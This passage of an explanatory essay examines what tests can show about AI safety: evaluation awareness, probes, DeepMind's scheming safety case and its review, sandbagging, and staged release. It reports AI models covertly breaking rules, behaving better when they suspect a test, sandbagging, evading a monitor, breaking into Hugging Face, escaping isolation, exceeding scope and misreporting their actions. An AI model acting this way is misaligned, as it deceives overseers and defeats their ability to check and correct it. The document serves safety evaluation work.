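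In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. In a varied set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning so that the model took the situation for a test, covert actions became rarer, and when they altered it so that the model didn't, covert actions became more common. Recognising a test therefore affected behaviour, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

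The alteration was necessary because simply comparing runs can mislead. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of its tests and breaks a rule in 1 per cent of those, but in 5 per cent of the rest. Its overall rate in testing is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%.

If the model never mistakes real work for a test, it might break the rule in 5 per cent of real cases, nearly three times as often as in testing. But the tests it failed to recognise may also have been harder or more tempting. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same.

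Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of the conversations produced by an automated auditor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals related to that suspicion, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. This suggests that awareness of being tested improved some of the test results, though it doesn't show how the model behaves with customers.

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. That same month, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model had mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

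Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a system behave better. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face knew that they were in an exercise, and attacked anyway. GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated attacks in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. If Astra noticed the simulation, it may have held back because someone was watching, or attacked more freely because no real target would be harmed. The test could therefore underestimate or overestimate how often Astra would attack real targets in the same situation.

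### More realistic tests

Testers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real work. OpenAI, for example, replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. The requests, files and mistakes were real, so the test had fewer artificial details that could give it away than an invented story about a company with a secret.

A replay still can't reproduce everything. If an agent sends a message that the original user never sent, someone has to invent the reply. Ordinary tasks also rarely contain the situations that worry testers most, such as an unexpected chance to disable a monitor. Adding such a situation makes a task less ordinary, but without it even 54,000 tasks may provide almost no evidence of how the agent would respond. Tests with live systems and real people are the most realistic, but they can cause the harm they are meant to prevent.

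Varying the details of a test also helps. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to respond in one way under a standard announcement of a test and in another way without it. The model did this perfectly with the standard wording, but when he reworded the announcements, it gave the intended response in only 16 per cent of 2,880 cases and no valid response in two-thirds of the cases. Even crude variation would have shown that something was wrong with this model, but a model whose behaviour depends on something the tester never varies would still pass.

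### Comparison with field behaviour

The university's engineers found Volkswagen's excess emissions by comparing the cars' emissions in tests with their emissions on the road. An AI developer can make a similar comparison by checking whether a model breaks rules, refuses requests or asks for permission as often in customer use as in testing. The developer doesn't need to know whether or how the model recognises a test.

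A few drives are enough to detect a difference of 5 to 35 times, but detecting smaller differences in how often rare events happen takes far more data. Suppose the parcel drone obeys one in 1,000 orders from strangers during tests and three in 1,000 in use. For an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the maker needs about 7,800 orders from strangers in each setting. If strangers try to give an order on one delivery in 100, the maker needs 780,000 real deliveries. Ten drones each making 20 deliveries a day would take more than ten years to complete them.

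Something other than the test may cause even a clear difference between the drone's behaviour in testing and in the field. Customers' gardens may be noisier than the test site, for example, so the drone may mishear who is speaking. The maker has to compare flights in similar conditions before concluding that the test caused the difference. It also needs to know which orders came from strangers, and in the field nobody has labelled them. Most of this evidence comes after release, although a limited trial with a person ready to take over can provide some of it earlier.

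### Measurements inside the model

With white-box access, a researcher can train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal states and indicates whether a particular condition is present. The researcher might use one to look for signs that the model classifies a situation as a test, even if its written reasoning contains no mention of this.

Srivastava calculates how much data an assessor needs to estimate the risk in use with a probe that detects the trigger. If the probe is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not the trigger is present, his formula requires about 62,000 inputs from real use, and as many test inputs, to estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The formula may be unreliable, because the preprint's proof still contains abandoned calculations.

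It also assumes that the assessor already has inputs from real use and knows how accurate the probe is. If the assessor could see which of those inputs led to a failure, counting the failures among about 740 of them would estimate the failure rate equally well. A probe is therefore most useful when people can't observe failures or can't safely let them happen.

A probe's accuracy is hard to measure because researchers need examples in which they already know whether the model believes it is being tested. They usually have to create these with obvious tests and obvious real tasks, so the probe may learn to recognise the style of those examples and miss cases where the model's suspicion is subtler. Santos-Grueiro points out that it remains an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects dependable aims rather than a superficial habit or behaviour specific to the tests.

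Suppressing a model's internal signal that it is being tested, as Anthropic did, gives stronger evidence than reading the signal, because researchers can see whether behaviour changes. But suppression may also damage other abilities or push the model into a state that never occurs in use. Researchers can check for this by making equally large random changes to the internal states. If the random changes cause just as much bad behaviour, the result is weak evidence that awareness of the test mattered. If only suppression does, awareness probably mattered in those tests, though the model may have other signals that the researchers haven't found.

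## What other evidence should a release decision rest on?

Flight logs, code reviews, measurements inside a model and reports from the field support different claims about a system. A safety case, the structured argument that the new UN rules require from car makers, sets out which evidence supports which claim. Writing one for even a simple limit shows how much of the argument needs evidence other than test flights.

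### A case for the ceiling

Bloomfield and colleagues build their templates from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence is a fact such as a set of flight logs, and an argument is the reason the evidence is good enough for the claim. The main claim is usually too broad to prove directly, so engineers divide it into smaller claims until each has its own evidence. They must also justify a "side claim", which is the reason the smaller claims are together enough to support the main one.

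Suppose the parcel drone has the runtime monitor and simple backup controller from the earlier example, with braking of 2 metres per second squared and a 6-metre margin for errors. The main claim is that, on deliveries inside its operational design domain, the drone never flies more than 120 metres above the ground directly beneath it.

| Smaller claim | Main support | A reason it might fail |
|---|---|---|
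| If its assumptions hold, the monitor's rule always leaves room to stop | Design analysis (a proof) | The proof ignores cliffs |
| The software follows that rule | Code review and tests | The maker installs a different version |
| The backup can always brake that hard | Test flights with the heaviest parcel in rising air | Every test used new motors |
| Errors and delays never add up to more than 6 metres | Bench tests, fault injection and a survey of the ground | The altimeter drifts with age |
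| The drone stays inside its design domain | Tests of the wind limit, then monitoring in service | Gusts between buildings exceed the forecast |

For the side claim, engineers list every way the drone could end up above 120 metres and check that each is ruled out by one of the five claims. This is design analysis too, and no number of clean flights can replace it.

The reasons in the last column are defeaters. A log of a flight at 124 metres would be a rebutting defeater because it contradicts the claim itself. The discovery that every test used new motors is an undercutting defeater because it only weakens the support for a claim.

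The maker would then have to test worn motors. If they slow the climb by 1.5 metres per second each second, a drone climbing at 5 metres per second needs 8.3 metres to stop instead of 6.25. The maker can replace motors sooner or set the monitor to take over at 105.7 metres instead of 107.75. The case then accounts for the effect of ageing, which the original tests missed.

### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

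No engineer can write a similar proof for a large AI model. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend. They didn't try to prove that Gemini had good aims, which a finite set of tests can't settle. They argued that it couldn't cause severe harm even if its aims were bad, in two steps:

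- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people. It would also need basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows relevant facts about itself and its setting and can use them.
- Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities, because it did badly in tests of both.

The first step relies on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The second step only has to show that the model lacks one of the two abilities. DeepMind also released its tests and listed many reasons its argument might fail, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test.

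*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They found the argument unusually explicit compared with other public justifications for releasing AI models, but thought the evidence was much weaker than the number of tests suggested.

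Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness probed essentially one ability, noticing that a task couldn't be finished without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs, so there were only about three distinct tests. This can greatly change how likely a model with situational awareness is to fail them all. Suppose such a model would fail any one kind of test 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because it uses tools badly. It would fail all of 11 independent tests about twice in a million attempts, but all of three independent tests 2.7 per cent of the time.

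The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests gave the case meaningful support. One required the model to hide evidence of its actions, and the other required it to get prohibited content past a monitor. Another test counted slightly against the case, because models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without being detected. Overall, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

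The reviewers also challenged the first step with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Each accident required only one bad change that passed ordinary checks, without any stealth. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could answer that its argument was about scheming, not accidents, but its main claim, as written, covered any severe harm by a misaligned model.

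### The counter-case on black-box testing

The reviewers also wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case doesn't justify its conclusion. One concerns black-box testing. The tests recorded what Gemini did in particular tasks, but the claim was that it lacked certain abilities. A model that leaves a configuration file alone may not understand its situation, or may understand it and choose not to act. DeepMind didn't prove that Gemini wasn't sandbagging, and didn't examine its internal states to tell which explanation was right.

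The counter-case also includes the claim that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of about one in a billion, which black-box testing alone can't demonstrate. This claim is less decisive, because nobody had established what failure rate would be acceptable for Gemini's use inside Google. But the objection to relying almost entirely on one kind of evidence doesn't depend on that rate. The drone's case would also be weak if every row of its table cited only test flights.

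The reviewers invited DeepMind to comment on a draft, but the published review doesn't include a reply. One point in DeepMind's favour is that the reviewers couldn't tell whether it had used the case to decide on a release or had meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. That standard was reasonable because DeepMind had cited the case in Gemini's official model card. The reviewers also say the gaps reflect the state of the field and not only DeepMind's work.

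Google's rules have changed since the original case. In September 2025, its *Frontier Safety Framework* described the thresholds for misalignment as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The April 2026 version added a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. A model that reaches this level needs an assessment of the remaining risk, but Google promises a safety case only for higher, "critical" levels. Google may also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies required.

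Testing for tendencies differs from testing for abilities. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8 per cent when the program running the test made stronger attempts to provoke them. They usually acted more safely when they recognised a test. These results add evidence about tendencies that the original case lacked, but they also come from behavioural tests.

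### Showing an ability and ruling it out

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make the general argument behind many of these objections in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but when a model fails, the testers may not have found the right way to use it. Tests therefore give a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

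In one computer security benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. When researchers on Project Naptime gave the same model better tools and procedures, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and 100 per cent when it could try several times.

The 3/n limit holds only for the tools used in the test, so it can't show what the system would do with better ones.

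According to Barnett and Thiergart, the gap matters less for misuse by people, because testers then need only be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Testers may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. This comparison doesn't help if the danger is that a model acts on its own, because the model might use abilities that no person had found. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that developers will always see a weak form of a dangerous ability as a warning before a strong form appears. If a developer tests at intervals, both forms could appear between two tests.

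Later work has only partly solved this problem. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes fine-tuning (further training on examples) as a promising way to reveal abilities that a model hides. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply the examples, but not for skills that no person has. For AI research ability, Google proposes using its own speed of progress as evidence of how much its models can contribute, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does. This is reasonable for outsiders, but it doesn't cover abilities that a model might use only for its own aims.

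Restrictions outside the model can also set an upper bound on what it can do. A model on a computer with no network connection can't attack a hospital's network, however skilled it is. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also has its strongest models try to escape from the isolated system. The upper bound then depends on the isolation, which engineers can inspect as well as test, though the July escape shows that they can get it wrong.

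### Access and independence

Testers with access to a model's internals can do more than read its states with a probe. They can also fine-tune its parameters to bring out hidden abilities, or remove its training to refuse. If the model still fails a test of an ability, the failure is stronger evidence that it lacks that ability, because these methods rule out some of the other explanations.

Many companies that use AI models can't examine the parameters. The drone's maker can't, for example, if it buys a language model as an online service. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) recommends that such companies concentrate on the finished application, with its real users, rules and tools. For the drone, this means sending strangers' orders through the complete system. The results are more relevant than a general score for the model, but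 they may no longer hold after the supplier updates the model.

Independent testers contribute expertise and ideas that the maker lacks, and they have less reason to want the system to pass. However, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators face potential conflicts of interest and have little power compared with the AI companies they assess. Independence also doesn't make the tests more informative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that evaluators learn much beyond the specific settings they test.

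Outside reviewers also need time and information. Barrett and colleagues spent four person-months on one round of comments, partly because they had to reconstruct details that DeepMind hadn't published. For example, they couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has proposed that laboratories share models for review up to 30 days before release. Four people working full time could do that much work in 30 days, but this would leave no time for the developer to respond or for the reviewers to check the response. Reviews would have to start earlier, while the developer is still training the model.

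### Who bears the risk of a staged release

A maker can also release a system in stages and use the record from each stage to justify the next. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to use by its staff, and another before it reaches customers. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* proposes five stages for self-driving cars, from tests with a safety driver to full commercial service without one.

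Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that a car without a driver exposes the public to the risk the maker is trying to measure. Starting with a small fleet puts fewer people at risk, but it doesn't make each car safer for the people near it, who may never have agreed to take part in a test. Koopman (2023) therefore lists safety during road testing as a separate requirement, alongside a safety case and feedback from the field.

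A safety driver reduces the risk in the early stages, but how much depends on how reliable the system is. Koopman (2019) describes a system that fails so rarely that even a fairly inattentive driver may be enough. Its safety then probably depends on whether the car can detect danger and warn the driver early enough to take over, a warning the Uber operator in Tempe did not get.

The reply to Koopman is that some evidence exists only in use. Before release, for example, nobody can measure how the drone's motors wear over two years of real deliveries. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, argue that cautious growth can be sound if the maker limits the risk of each stage. They estimate a "confidence horizon" rather than try to prove an extremely low accident rate. This horizon is how much longer a system can operate before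 the chance of an accident exceeds an acceptable level.

A simple version for the drone starts with the engineers' confidence, θ, that it can't break its ceiling at all. If they are wrong, it does so on an unknown share p of its flights. After n clean flights, the chance of at least one breach in the next m flights is

(1 − θ)[(1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(n+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

A cautious assessor uses the value of p that makes this chance largest. If p were very high, the drone would probably have exceeded its ceiling already, and if p were very low, the next flights would probably be clean too, so the worst value lies in between. Suppose the engineers were 90 per cent confident at the start and the drone has made 1,000 clean flights.

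| Further flights | Highest chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% |

If the regulator accepts a 1 per cent chance, the horizon is about 290 flights. Ten drones making 20 deliveries a day each would reach it in a day and a half, and 100 drones in about a seventh of a day. If those flights are clean too, the horizon for the next stage is about 29 per cent longer. But after ten such stages, the drones would have made about 12,000 more flights, with a total chance of a breach of up to 7.6 per cent. The regulator therefore has to limit the risk of the whole programme as well as that of the next stage.

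The calculation also assumes that the drone and its working conditions stay the same. Bishop and colleagues expect their approach to be easiest to apply to small numbers of vehicles in protected places, such as heavy trucks in an open mine, and hardest to apply to cars that millions of people drive anywhere.

This reply only partly answers Koopman. The 90 per cent came from design analysis and tests that the maker completed before the first customer's flight. If the engineers had begun with little confidence, the first stage would have been dangerous however small it was. A staged release can check a safety case that is already strong enough for the first stage, but it shouldn't be used to fill a gap in one. Waymo (2025) describes judging readiness before deployment, then using data from the road to check its predictions.

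Monitoring determines how much harm a mistake in the case can do. Suppose a fault injures someone on one flight in 1,000, and the fleet makes 200 flights a day. The expected number of injuries is 0.2 if the maker finds the fault and grounds the drones after a day, and six if that takes a month. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of its frontier models with tools, but it notes that monitors work less well if a model leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning.

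### When a pass stops being valid

DeepMind expected its safety case to cover Gemini's immediate successors for about four months. Barrett and colleagues object that this limit was informal and not tied to anything measurable. They also point out that the case depended on Gemini lacking useful abilities, such as planning and situational awareness, so DeepMind's work to improve the product would weaken the case. They recommend stating in advance which changes to the model, its uses or its measured abilities would invalidate the case.

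The drone's safety case makes this easier, because each claim has its own evidence. The maker can look up which claims a change affects.

| Change | Evidence it voids | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier parcels or new motors | Braking strength | Test flights near the ceiling |
| Deliveries in a new city | Accuracy of the ground map, wind and kinds of event | The survey and a small first stage |
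| A retrained pilot | Results for deliveries and avoiding obstacles | Those tests, and a count of how often the monitor takes over |
| An edited monitor | Almost the whole case for the ceiling | The proof, the code review and the tests |
| A new language model for commands | Refusals of strangers' orders | Every class of bad command |

A small change can mean the proof no longer applies, even if the software stays the same. Suppose the 6-metre margin covers 3 metres of altimeter error, 2 metres of error in the ground map, and half a metre for the delay between checks. If a new map can be wrong by 4 metres, the total rises from 5.5 to 7.5 metres, which exceeds the margin. After any change, the maker should also repeat a fixed set of tests on the whole system, because a table like this can miss interactions. The school-bus fault in Waymo's cars, for example, came from new predictions that triggered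 an old feature.

AI developers must decide how large a change to a model must be before it requires new tests. Google repeats its full assessment of severe risks before releasing a new version if the model has become meaningfully more capable and this could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. It checks for gains in capability after rounds of further training. This rule could miss a version that behaves worse without being more capable. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld partly for exceeding its scope, was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI found this only because it tested the new version's behaviour again.

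Some changes are outside the maker's control. GPT-4 Turbo went from exploiting 5 per cent of the flaws to 71 per cent because other people had built better tools for it. The model was the same, so a rule that requires new tests only for a new version would have left the 5 per cent result in force.
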